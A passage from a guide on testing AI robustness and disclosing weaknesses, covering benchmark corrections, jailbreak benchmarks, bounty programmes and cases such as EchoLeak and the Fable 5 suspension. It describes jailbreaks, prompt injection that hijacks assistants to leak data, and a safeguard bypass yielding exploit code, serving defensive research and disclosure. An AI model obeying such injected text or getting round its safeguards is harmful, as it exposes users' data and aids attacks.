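Defences that break these conditions often stop the standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool, and testing each one properly takes an attack designed by hand for that defence. The conditions also exclude some good work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and even help prove it mathematically, and that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They plan to relax the conditions if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

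A new entry also needs a public paper describing the method, and its authors must share the model's weights with the organisers, who then run the standard evaluation themselves. The weights don't have to be public, but a finder or other outsider can check or correct the score only if they are. The organisers may temporarily list a model without receiving its weights if its authors have run the evaluation, but they mark the score as unverified and can remove the entry later.

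The standard evaluation, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit results from other attacks through a form on the project's public code site. If an outside attack achieves a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists that figure next to the AutoAttack score, in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. The lower figure can also come from the researchers who developed the defence. In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in its developers' tests, a difference of two pictures.

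Some corrections are much larger. A defence by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. The RobustBench team noticed that an attack that ignores the gradient had done much better than the attacks that follow it, a common sign that a defence is distorting the gradient. They adapted their attack and reduced the accuracy to 7.40%, which is 1,110 more failures per 10,000 images. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever it detects this pattern, and the leaderboard marks the model's score as potentially unreliable.

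This combination of a fixed test and outside corrections works better than either would alone. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to test the defences it listed, and Croce and colleagues observe that the volunteers did not test them often enough. A fixed test guarantees that every model faces at least one serious attack, but designers can learn to pass it, and outside attacks catch some of those cases.

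Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in deployment, where attackers may not stay within the benchmark's limits.

### Corrections in practice

Published defences often turn out to be much weaker than their authors believed. By late 2020 RobustBench listed four proposed defences, two of them published at major conferences, with robust accuracy below 2%, compared with zero for an undefended model.

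The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted Sabre, a defence against altered pictures, for 2024. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking such defences, re-evaluated it that year in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*. He traced its apparent robustness to a bug in Sabre's evaluation code. After he corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

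Sabre's developers responded by revising the defence and adding a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the revised version, and correcting one more line of code reduced its robust accuracy to below the baseline. They changed the defence again after he posted his paper, and he again reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

The authors had evidently heard of the first failure before Carlini published, since his paper already covered their revision. Readers therefore didn't have to wonder whether the revision solved the problem. But if he had agreed to wait until the authors were satisfied with a new version, other researchers would have gone on trusting the original. A finder should publish the result on the version that was tested and treat each revision as a new model with a new number. Because the authors had released their code, Carlini could identify the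 faulty line, and anyone who doubted him could change it as he did and rerun the test.

Language-model defences have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The twelve were not a random sample, so we can't infer what share of all defences would fail. But the result does show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence of robustness, and that a finder who has tried only those attacks has more testing to do.

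### Open attack prompts

JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, applies the idea of checkable proof to language models. According to Maple and colleagues, it requires anyone who submits an attack to release the attack artifacts openly. The central artifact of a jailbreak is the prompt, so other researchers can send the same prompts to the same model and examine its responses, much as they could run a classifier on the 600 altered pictures.

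The comparison isn't perfect, because somebody has to judge the answers. A wrong label on a picture is plainly wrong, but a model may refuse politely and then supply half of what the user asked for. JailbreakBench uses another language model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Maple and colleagues cite an objection from StrongREJECT, a rival benchmark, that yes-or-no scoring can exaggerate an attack's success, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing useful. Releasing the answers along with the prompts lets a sceptical reader judge the answers again.

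Maple and colleagues raise a different problem with open prompts. Developers can train a model to refuse the published prompts, which improves its score even if it is no more robust to new ones. They keep their own benchmark's prompts secret, which makes the benchmark considerably harder for others to check.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark measures how much more often a language model gives unsafe answers when someone disguises a harmful request. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, three small (Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B) and five large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). They chose the models by a written rule based mainly on monthly downloads, with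 at most one model per company in each size class.

The benchmark starts from 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. To select them, the team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that had produced an unsafe answer from at least two. It then preferred prompts that most models had handled safely, since a jailbreak needs a safeguard to defeat. Two people picked the final 24 for each hazard from the best 75.

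Each model received every seed in plain form and again in disguised forms. The team took its twelve attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and left one out of the analysis because the automatic judge could not handle it. The difference between the two unsafe-response rates is called the resilience gap. Across all models and hazards,

$$18.65\%-11.08\%=7.57\text{ percentage points}.$$

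The gap varied widely by model and type of request. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. These three may have recognised the disguise and refused, failed to understand the disguised request, or given answers that the judge misread. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Attacks raised the unsafe rate most for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for weapons capable of mass harm, from 3.65% to 17.85%. Models usually refuse such requests when they are stated plainly, so a jailbreak has more refusals to overcome.

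The automatic judge is the weakest part of the measurement. When the team compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If a share $p$ of all answers were truly unsafe, a judge with those error rates would report an unsafe rate of

$$0.836\,p+0.379\,(1-p),$$

which is at least 37.9% whatever the value of $p$. The benchmark reported 18.65% under attack. The answers used for the comparison may have been harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark, which would include many plain refusals. Either way, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues themselves advise against reading the absolute rates as precise, and consider the judge good enough for ranking models against each other. That is plausible if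 the judge makes similar mistakes on every model, but they concede that it may not.

#### Notice and refusal

The team gave each model's developer 14 days' notice before publication. When MLCommons announced the policy behind this rule, it said the policy balanced notice and a practice test for developers against timely results. For an open-weight model, the notice, like an email to a paper's authors, gives the developer a chance to check the version and the licence and to object to an error.

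A developer of an open-weight model can decline publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking. None of the eight models had such a licence, and all eight appear by name. MLCommons was more accommodating with an earlier general safety benchmark, for which it listed three systems that it left out because their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results: xAI's Grok-3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and an NVIDIA model built on Llama. For the draft version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tested open-weight models but removed their names from its report, as its policy requires for benchmarks still in development.

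The narrow rule is right for models that anyone can download. If developers could veto unfavourable results, a public table would show mostly the models that did well, and readers couldn't tell that other results were missing. An outsider could also run much the same test and publish the results without asking the developer. The rule would be harder to apply to closed models, which the team left out of version 1.0 partly because the companies' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

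Notice is most useful when it comes with evidence. A developer who learns only that a model scored badly can confirm little beyond the version number. Maple and colleagues recommend giving affected organisations controlled access to the detailed records, and a developer who doubts a score should ask for that access, because mistakes happen. After running the tests, the team discovered that one attack had used a Qwen model to help write its prompts, and that the same model was among the eight under test. This could make Qwen look worse than it should. The team kept both the model and the attack, disclosed the overlap, and calculated that removing the attack would not change Qwen's grade.

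#### What MLCommons withheld

Maple and colleagues published each model's overall grade and resilience gap, the scoring rules, and the judge's error rates. They published results for each hazard and each attack category only as averages over all eight models. They withheld the rest, treating every release as irreversible and considering the worst realistic harm it could do.

| Withheld | Reason |
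|---|---|
| The names of the individual attacks, the disguised prompts and the code | Criminals could reuse them, and developers could train models to pass the test |
| The models and prompts that make up the automatic judge | Developers could tune a model to satisfy the judge instead of the safety standard |
| Each model's results for each hazard and each category of attack | The results are too imprecise to publish without a margin of error, and the team could not calculate an adequate one |

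Approved auditors and researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. For weapons of mass harm, the team expects never to publish results more detailed than the average over all models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish more detailed results in later versions, because child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

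These precautions are reasonable for a large collection of working jailbreaks, but they weaken the result as a measurement, because readers of the MLCommons figures have to trust the team or whoever audits it, whereas they can check a RobustBench correction themselves. Someone who publishes a single correction to a single research model will seldom need such secrecy. The section "How much detail to publish, and when" covers the wider argument about withholding detail.

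#### How imprecise 24 seeds are

The decision to withhold results for each model and hazard is easy to defend with arithmetic. Each such result without an attack rests on 24 prompts, so a single unsafe answer moves the rate by more than 4 points. Suppose that a model's measured rate for one hazard is 18.65%, the benchmark's average under attack. If the 24 prompts were a random sample, the standard error would be

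$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1865\times 0.8135}{24}}\approx 0.08,$$

or 8 percentage points. The usual 95% range runs from about 3% to 34%, which covers both a fairly safe model and a poor one. Two models would have to differ by about 22 points before anyone could be confident, on these prompts alone, that one was safer than the other.

A perfect score is hardly more informative. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one in ten prompts of this kind has a $0.9^{24}\approx 8\%$ chance of passing all 24. If the test included eight such models, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be about even.

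Averaging over the eight models reduces uncertainty less than the number of answers suggests, because every model answered the same 24 prompts. The 1.56% for violent crime without an attack is three unsafe answers out of 192, but if the prompts were unusually easy to answer safely, every model would look safer than it is. Applying eleven attacks to each seed prompt has the same drawback. The prompts are also not a random sample, since the team chose them partly based on how earlier models had answered.

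A model's overall rate without an attack is calculated from all 264 seeds. For a rate of 11%, the same formula gives a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% margin of about 4, not counting the judge's mistakes. This is precise enough to separate a good model from a bad one, but not to rank two similar models.

In the invented correction, by contrast, the finder produced 600 failures that others could check one by one, so nobody had to estimate anything. Someone who finds a jailbreak for a research language model should likewise report, where possible, the exact prompts tried, the number of tries and the number of successes. A percentage based on a couple of dozen prompts should include its margin of error.

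### Whether researchers should have given notice

Lent and colleagues checked the 80 language-security papers in their survey for statements of coordinated disclosure and found none. They call the consequences "alarming", because criminals could use weaknesses that nobody has reported to the organisations responsible.

However, the survey counts only private reports that researchers mentioned in their papers. Lent and colleagues searched each paper for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". A team that emailed a developer but left this out of its paper would count the same as a team that told nobody. The true number of private reports may therefore be above zero, but the survey gives no way to estimate it.

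Most of the papers also attacked or defended open models. BERT and RoBERTa, older language models from Google and Meta that anyone can download, were popular targets. Some teams trained small models of their own and had nobody to notify about flaws in them. A team that attacks BERT could write to Google, but Google can't repair the copies other people have already downloaded. Lent and colleagues observe that retraining a model can be prohibitively expensive and that the organisation hosting an open model may no longer maintain it. Researchers are also under pressure to test ever more models, while each private report requires personal correspondence.

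Publishing these papers without an embargo is mostly a reasonable reading of the norm, since a delay would usually have protected nobody. But old models may still have users. BERT and RoBERTa, as Lent and colleagues point out, are still widely used. ("Findings that affect both open models and deployed systems" covers research models and defences that turn out to have real users.) The same reasoning also doesn't apply to the papers that attacked proprietary models such as OpenAI's, because those models had an owner who could act on a warning. Not saying whether the owner received one looks like neglect.

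Not emailing BERT's developers probably harmed few people, but another of the survey's findings is arguably worse for measurements on open models. Lent and colleagues could find no usable code for 36% of the papers, which either had no link or linked to a broken page or an empty folder. They worry that defenders lose time rebuilding an attack that criminals will rebuild anyway. Missing code also makes a robustness measurement hard to check, and without the failing inputs, readers have to take the result on trust.

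Lent and colleagues advise researchers to report a weakness 60 to 90 days before publication where coordinated disclosure is possible. For open-weight models, they ask only for a best-effort attempt to alert the model's provider or hosting site. Most companies that offer models as a service have a channel for bug reports. For a smaller project, the finder can email the paper's authors or open an issue where the model is hosted, such as on GitHub or Hugging Face. Email is the better first step because an issue on a public project is usually visible to everyone immediately, and the authors may still find a mistake in the result.

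Lent and colleagues also ask researchers to state in the paper what they did and why. Doing so removes most of the ambiguity in the survey and usually takes only two sentences, for example: "We searched for products built on this model and found none. We sent its authors the failing inputs and our code on 3 March, and they confirmed the result on 9 March."

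## Reporting a weakness in a deployed system

A weakness in a deployed system can hurt people before the company that runs it knows about it. Whoever finds the weakness has to test the system without harming its users and then report the result to someone who can act on it. Reporting is often harder than testing, because many companies have no channel for it and the rest disagree about which AI failures they want reported.

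### From first test to publication

1. Stay within authorised testing. A company that invites reports usually lists the products that outsiders may test and the methods they may use, and the finder should read the list before starting. Every account involved should be the finder's own. One can play the attacker and another the victim, an arrangement that OpenAI requires in its safety bounty, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The legal protection this gives is a matter for "What law and licence terms require".

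2. Stop as soon as the effect is clear. If an assistant can leak a user's files, the finder can put an invented secret in the second test account and show that it comes out. In the rules of its security bounty, Anthropic asks researchers to go no further than the minimum that proves a weakness, to keep no data, and to report anything they reach by accident.

3. Find the channel. Many companies post a security.txt file, a short file in a standard place on their website with the address for reports. Anthropic's links to a reporting form and a policy, and expires on 31 December 2026. An expired file may lead to an inbox that nobody reads. The next places to look are the company's security page and the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reporting programmes for many companies.

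4. Write the report in enough detail for a stranger to repeat the test.

5. Agree a publication date. The finder should propose one in the first message, and 45 or 90 days is a normal starting point. A company that hosts its own model can repair it for every user at once, so the extra weeks that people need to install a software patch seldom apply.

6. Retest the fix with the original inputs and some new variations, because a company may have blocked the exact example and left the weakness in place.

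7. Publish what failed, the dates of the report and the fix, and anything that remains open.

Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, broke into OpenAI's systems while taking part in its bounty programme. They reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository, and proved it by submitting a proposed change to the code. They did not explore sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. The proposed change was good proof because OpenAI could check it without anyone copying a secret. But some companies would not have authorised the access needed to submit it. Anthropic forbids attacks that compromise any account other than the researcher's own, so a researcher working under its rules should report a weakness as soon as such access looks possible.

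### What the report should contain

One model often reaches users through many products. Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, with or without extended reasoning, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' software. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a failure they need to know which of these the finder used, and also where the finder was, because laws differ between countries. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, so the finder has to volunteer the rest. An invented report on an email assistant might look like this:

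| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and model | The email assistant in the company's office software, which names its model on the settings page |
| Version and date | No version number shown; tested from 4 to 6 May |
| Access route and place | Web application, paid business account, Ireland |
| Settings | All defaults, with web search switched on |
| Result | 12 successes in 200 tries, each in a new conversation |
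| Impact | The assistant sent an invented password from the second test account to an outside address |
| Evidence | Inputs and full records of all 200 tries, including the 188 failures |
| Publication | Nobody else knows; publication proposed for 5 August |

Staff who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that the publication line is critical for deciding which cases to handle first. Across the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google ask for it.

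A report of a weakness in a deployed system needs a working demonstration. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI tools, and requires finders to validate every weakness themselves. OpenAI pays a higher bounty for a good report because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the fault, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

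### An attack that works 6% of the time

The invented attack succeeded in 12 of 200 tries, or 6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate probably lies between about 3.5% and 10% (a 95% interval). That sounds like a minor problem, but an attacker can try again. In 50 independent tries the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.06)^{50}\approx 95\%.$$

Even at the lower end of the interval, the chance is about 83%. The attacker can also spread the tries across many people. If 50 people's assistants read the same hostile message, the attacker can expect about three victims.

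This attack would nonetheless fail the reproducibility requirement in OpenAI's safety bounty. The programme accepts reports of outside text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The attack's success rate is too far below that threshold for chance variation in sampling to make up the difference.

A threshold is useful in practice because engineers can hardly fix a failure they never see. An engineer who tries the hypothetical attack ten times has a 54% chance of never seeing it work. But the threshold measures how easily staff can confirm a report, which is a poor guide to how many users an attacker could reach.

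Someone who finds an attack with a low success rate should still report it and make it easy to confirm. If the attack works 6% of the time, an engineer needs 49 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and the finder should include that number in the report. The finder can also give the success rate for a realistic campaign. Twelve independent tries have about a 52% chance of producing at least one success, although OpenAI has not said whether it would count such a series as one reproducible behaviour. OpenAI considers some flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

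All these figures hold only if the tries are independent. If the attack works only when web search is on, 50 tries against an account with search switched off will give 50 failures, which is another reason to record the settings.

The same arithmetic applies to retesting. An attack that still works 6% of the time has a 29% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 failures are not enough to show that the fix works. The finder should make at least 49 new tries before telling anyone that it does.

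### Which failures companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner and looked for policies on company websites, in security.txt files and on bounty platforms. About 40% paid for reports, and another 16% had a formal policy but offered no money. Some gave only a contact address.

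Percentages from this study are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The industry-wide figures are percentages of companies, while those for particular failures are percentages of only the policies that mention the failure.

| Finding | Count | Share | Share of all 264 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 96 of 264 companies | 36% | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI risks | 48 of 264 companies | 18% | 18% |
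| Unauthorised data access in scope | 9 of 9 mentions | 100% | at most 3.4% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) in scope | 9 of 10 mentions | 90% | at most 3.4% |
| Adversarial examples in scope | 4 of 5 mentions | 80% | at most 1.5% |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 of 14 mentions | 71% | at most 3.8% |
| Harmful output in scope | 10 of 22 mentions | 45% | at most 3.8% |
| Jailbreaks in scope | 3 of 11 mentions | 27% | at most 1.1% |

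Only five policies mention adversarial examples, too few to conclude that four in five AI companies want reports of them. If one company changed its policy, the figure would move by 20 points.

A company may act on a report of an AI weakness even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. Of the 264 companies Piao and colleagues studied, 115 accept reports but have not updated their policies for AI. One of them, the maker of the Cursor code editor, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Only seven companies explicitly rejected all AI reports. The larger obstacle is that 96 have no reporting channel, and most of those publish no security information.

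Eight companies said they exclude some failures because reports of them show too little impact, seven because the model is behaving as expected, and five because nobody can reproduce the failure reliably. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. A finder should therefore start with the consequence. Any security team will recognise the problem in "Your assistant sent one customer's email to another", but a team that reads only "prompt injection in your assistant" has to work out whether anything happened.

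Piao and colleagues studied policies up to August 2025, and some have since changed. They listed OpenAI among eight companies that directed reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI opened its paid safety bounty in March 2026.

### Rules at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI runs two public bounty programmes. The older one covers security and rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The newer one covers safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and SecurityWeek reported its maximum reward as $7,500. The same staff sort reports for both programmes and can move a report from one to the other, so submitting to the wrong one does the finder little harm.

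Anthropic has separate reporting channels for different kinds of weakness. Its security bounty covers faults in infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, which can be reported by email. Another programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Since mid-2026 Anthropic has also had a channel for cyber jailbreaks, which make its Claude Fable 5 model help with attacks on computer systems.

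Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, compare the companies from a researcher's perspective in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They find that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak of a leading model.

| Channel | What it accepts | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
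| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, the programming interface and other products | Up to 172,000 dollars with bonuses | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account restrictions | Excludes jailbreaks; hijacking must work at least half the time | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, private campaigns | Jailbreaks for chosen harms, such as biological risk | By application, with a confidentiality agreement | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
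| Anthropic, security | Faults in infrastructure and code | Publication after written confirmation from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information on biological threats | By application, with a confidentiality agreement; up to 35,000 dollars | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no confidentiality agreement | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
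| Google, AI bounty | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Harmful content goes to other channels | Longpre and colleagues |
| Meta | Conventional failures, such as access to other users' accounts | Excludes jailbreaks and model content | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

Despite Meta's exclusions, Piao and colleagues counted it, with Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, among the nine companies that most actively invite AI reports.

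Piao and colleagues quote two reasons Google has given for leaving jailbreaks out: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is sound when a chatbot swears at the person who tricked it, but not when its answer helps somebody build a weapon, because that endangers people outside the session. The second is true of jailbreaks in general, but a company can still block a particular one.

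Google directs users who find harmful answers to reporting tools inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single answer, and they received no acknowledgement after rating an answer as unsafe. Such tools may help Google count bad answers, but they are useless for reporting a serious jailbreak.

Even when a company's bounty rules exclude a weakness, the finder still has to decide whether to warn the company. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how an outside evaluator can make that decision. Transluce, an AI research organisation, treats most problems with a model's behaviour as flaws, but it groups universal jailbreaks and a few other severe safeguard failures with security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of those. A finder can also give advance notice by sending the company's security contact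 a short message asking who should receive the report.

### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

Researchers who join Anthropic's model safety programme may say that it exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's agreement likewise covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

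Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that this secrecy has no end date. Embargoes in conventional security last a few months and allow finders to warn other affected parties in the meantime. The AI agreements leave unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them. The public can't learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. Companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a motive to play down failures. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on social media instead, which is worse for everyone.

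The companies have a serious reason for some secrecy. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of its latest model with the safeguards in place. Publishing the questions, or a prompt that makes the model answer them, could help someone plan an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this danger. Anthropic also says it wants one legitimate, central place for people to report jailbreaks, and payment gives them a reason to use it.

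None of this explains why a researcher should stay silent about a jailbreak that no longer works. The best argument for silence is that it may still work on another company's model, but that is a reason to tell the other company, which the agreement forbids without permission. Anthropic takes the opposite position in its security bounty, where it supports publication once both sides have agreed on the timing and promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar weaknesses elsewhere. It would be odd if a fault in code deserved more openness than a fault in safeguards that several companies may share.

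Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a sensible compromise. Agreements would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential permanently, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the weakness was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also warn governments and other affected developers at any time. The companies would lose control over some bad publicity but would not have to release anything that helps an attacker.

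They also suggest that companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, but this claim is weaker. They cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks could help people sue a developer. This is a motive, but they have no evidence that any company has left a report unanswered because of it.

Until the terms change, a finder should decide before signing whether being able to publish matters more than the bounty. Someone who already has a result should ask in writing whether the agreement would cover that result.

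### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Quartz, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

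Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

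People dispute whether this was a jailbreak. The Register reported in June that Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, said the researchers had made an ordinary request. She described herself as the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report.

These accounts warrant some caution because they mostly come from one side. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was safe, and Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic. It is well established that the Amazon report preceded the suspension, but less certain how much weight the government gave the report.

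Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This is evidence that companies can do something about a reported jailbreak. However, the classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests than before.

A finder who reports that a model helped with a dangerous task should include a baseline, stating whether older or freely available models can do the same task when asked directly. If everyone had agreed on that comparison in June, it would have been much easier to judge whether the finding justified withdrawing the model. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a severity scale that uses such comparisons, discussed in "How much detail to publish, and when".

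Anthropic announced its cyber jailbreak channel, which takes submissions through HackerOne, in the same statement as the model's return. The channel is much more open than the company's biological programme, because researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The timing supports this explanation, though Anthropic may also consider biological information more dangerous to release. Either way, the company has shown that it can receive jailbreak reports without a confidentiality agreement.

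### Two reports and what came of them

In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and colleagues showed that changes to a text too small for a reader to notice could cause failures in commercial language services, including Microsoft and Google products for tasks such as translation and detecting abusive comments. The researchers reported the problem to the companies. According to Piao and colleagues, the companies gave little response, and most did not introduce fixes at the time.

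The disclosure of EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, went better. The weakness let an attacker obtain a user's private information without the user clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. On 11 June Microsoft published the weakness as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, and said that no customers had been affected.

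Several differences probably contributed to the outcomes. EchoLeak involved one responsible company and an obvious victim, whose confidential data could reach a stranger. Boucher and colleagues found a loss of accuracy in many companies' products, and no company could identify a particular customer who had been harmed. Companies were also less prepared in 2021. Piao and colleagues found only three that changed their reporting policies for AI in 2021 and 2022 combined, compared with at least twenty in 2024.

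Even in the successful case, a strict 90-day deadline would have expired by about 1 May, probably before Microsoft had finished the repair. Publishing then would have exposed customers who could do little to protect themselves. A finder should be willing to extend a deadline when the company is visibly working on a repair and can give a date for it, but not when the company has stopped replying, because the extension would then protect nobody.

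### When nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a finder who gets no further reply cannot know whether the danger remains.

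Many companies acknowledge a report within two or three working days, so a finder who has heard nothing after a week can reasonably send a reminder through a second channel. The finder should keep a record of each attempt and involve a coordinator if no human has replied after two weeks.

CERT/CC is the obvious choice for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports about any company's systems, lets the finder remain anonymous, and may have contacts that an outsider lacks. Its form takes more work than most, with 13 required fields to the four on OpenAI's security bounty form. The finder should attach the original report and the record of attempts. CERT/CC cannot force a company to repair anything, but under its 45-day rule, the company can no longer delay publication indefinitely by not responding.

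If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder can publish a warning that tells users how to protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature. Withholding the working attack is usually right at this stage. It is essential for a jailbreak that produces instructions for weapons, because those instructions are just as dangerous when the company hasn't responded.

### FLARE-AI

Finding the right recipient is harder when a weakness affects several companies. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report such findings, and the answer was often to fill in several forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine provided for public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven questions for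 OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might share the same weakness.

FLARE-AI is a free reporting form with openly available code. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

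A "yes" to the third question stops the normal process and displays guidance on the proper authorities. In many places possessing such material is a crime, even as evidence of a flaw, so a finder should not save it or attach it to a report. Few of the 12 systems surveyed gave guidance on this, though Google's bounty programme directs researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content.

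After completing the report, the finder can download it and send it by hand, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests relevant recipients when the finder names an affected model, and sends everyone chosen the same machine-readable report. By default, it does not store reports centrally, which removes one attractive target for thieves.

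Sending one report to several recipients should save much repetitive work, but it also makes it easy to tell too many people too soon. A developer needs the attack to repair its model, while a public incident database may exist to publish what it receives. For an unfixed weakness, the finder should first send the report only to the affected companies and, if necessary, a coordinator, and send it to the databases after publication.

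Longpre and colleagues had security researchers report real flaws through early versions of FLARE-AI, then corrected confusing terms and added missing options. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Those outcomes depend largely on whether companies respond to the reports they receive. A better form would not have helped Barton-Cooper, for example, who had already found the right address.

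Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade jailbreaks by one published standard, notify every affected developer at the same time under a limited embargo, and pay finders from a fund that the developers share. They regard FLARE-AI, which can pass reports into CERT/CC's process, as a first step. A shared organisation would be most useful for findings like those of Boucher and colleagues, where each company could wait for another to act first.

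## Findings that affect both open models and deployed systems

An attack that works on an openly released model sometimes also works on a deployed product, such as a commercial chatbot or a service built on that model. The finder then has a measurement that other researchers need and a weakness that someone has to fix. Usually the finder can publish the measurement as soon as it is checked and withhold only the details that would let a reader attack the product immediately. Sometimes the measurement can't be separated from those details, and the finder has to delay publishing both.

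### When an attack on open models also works on commercial ones

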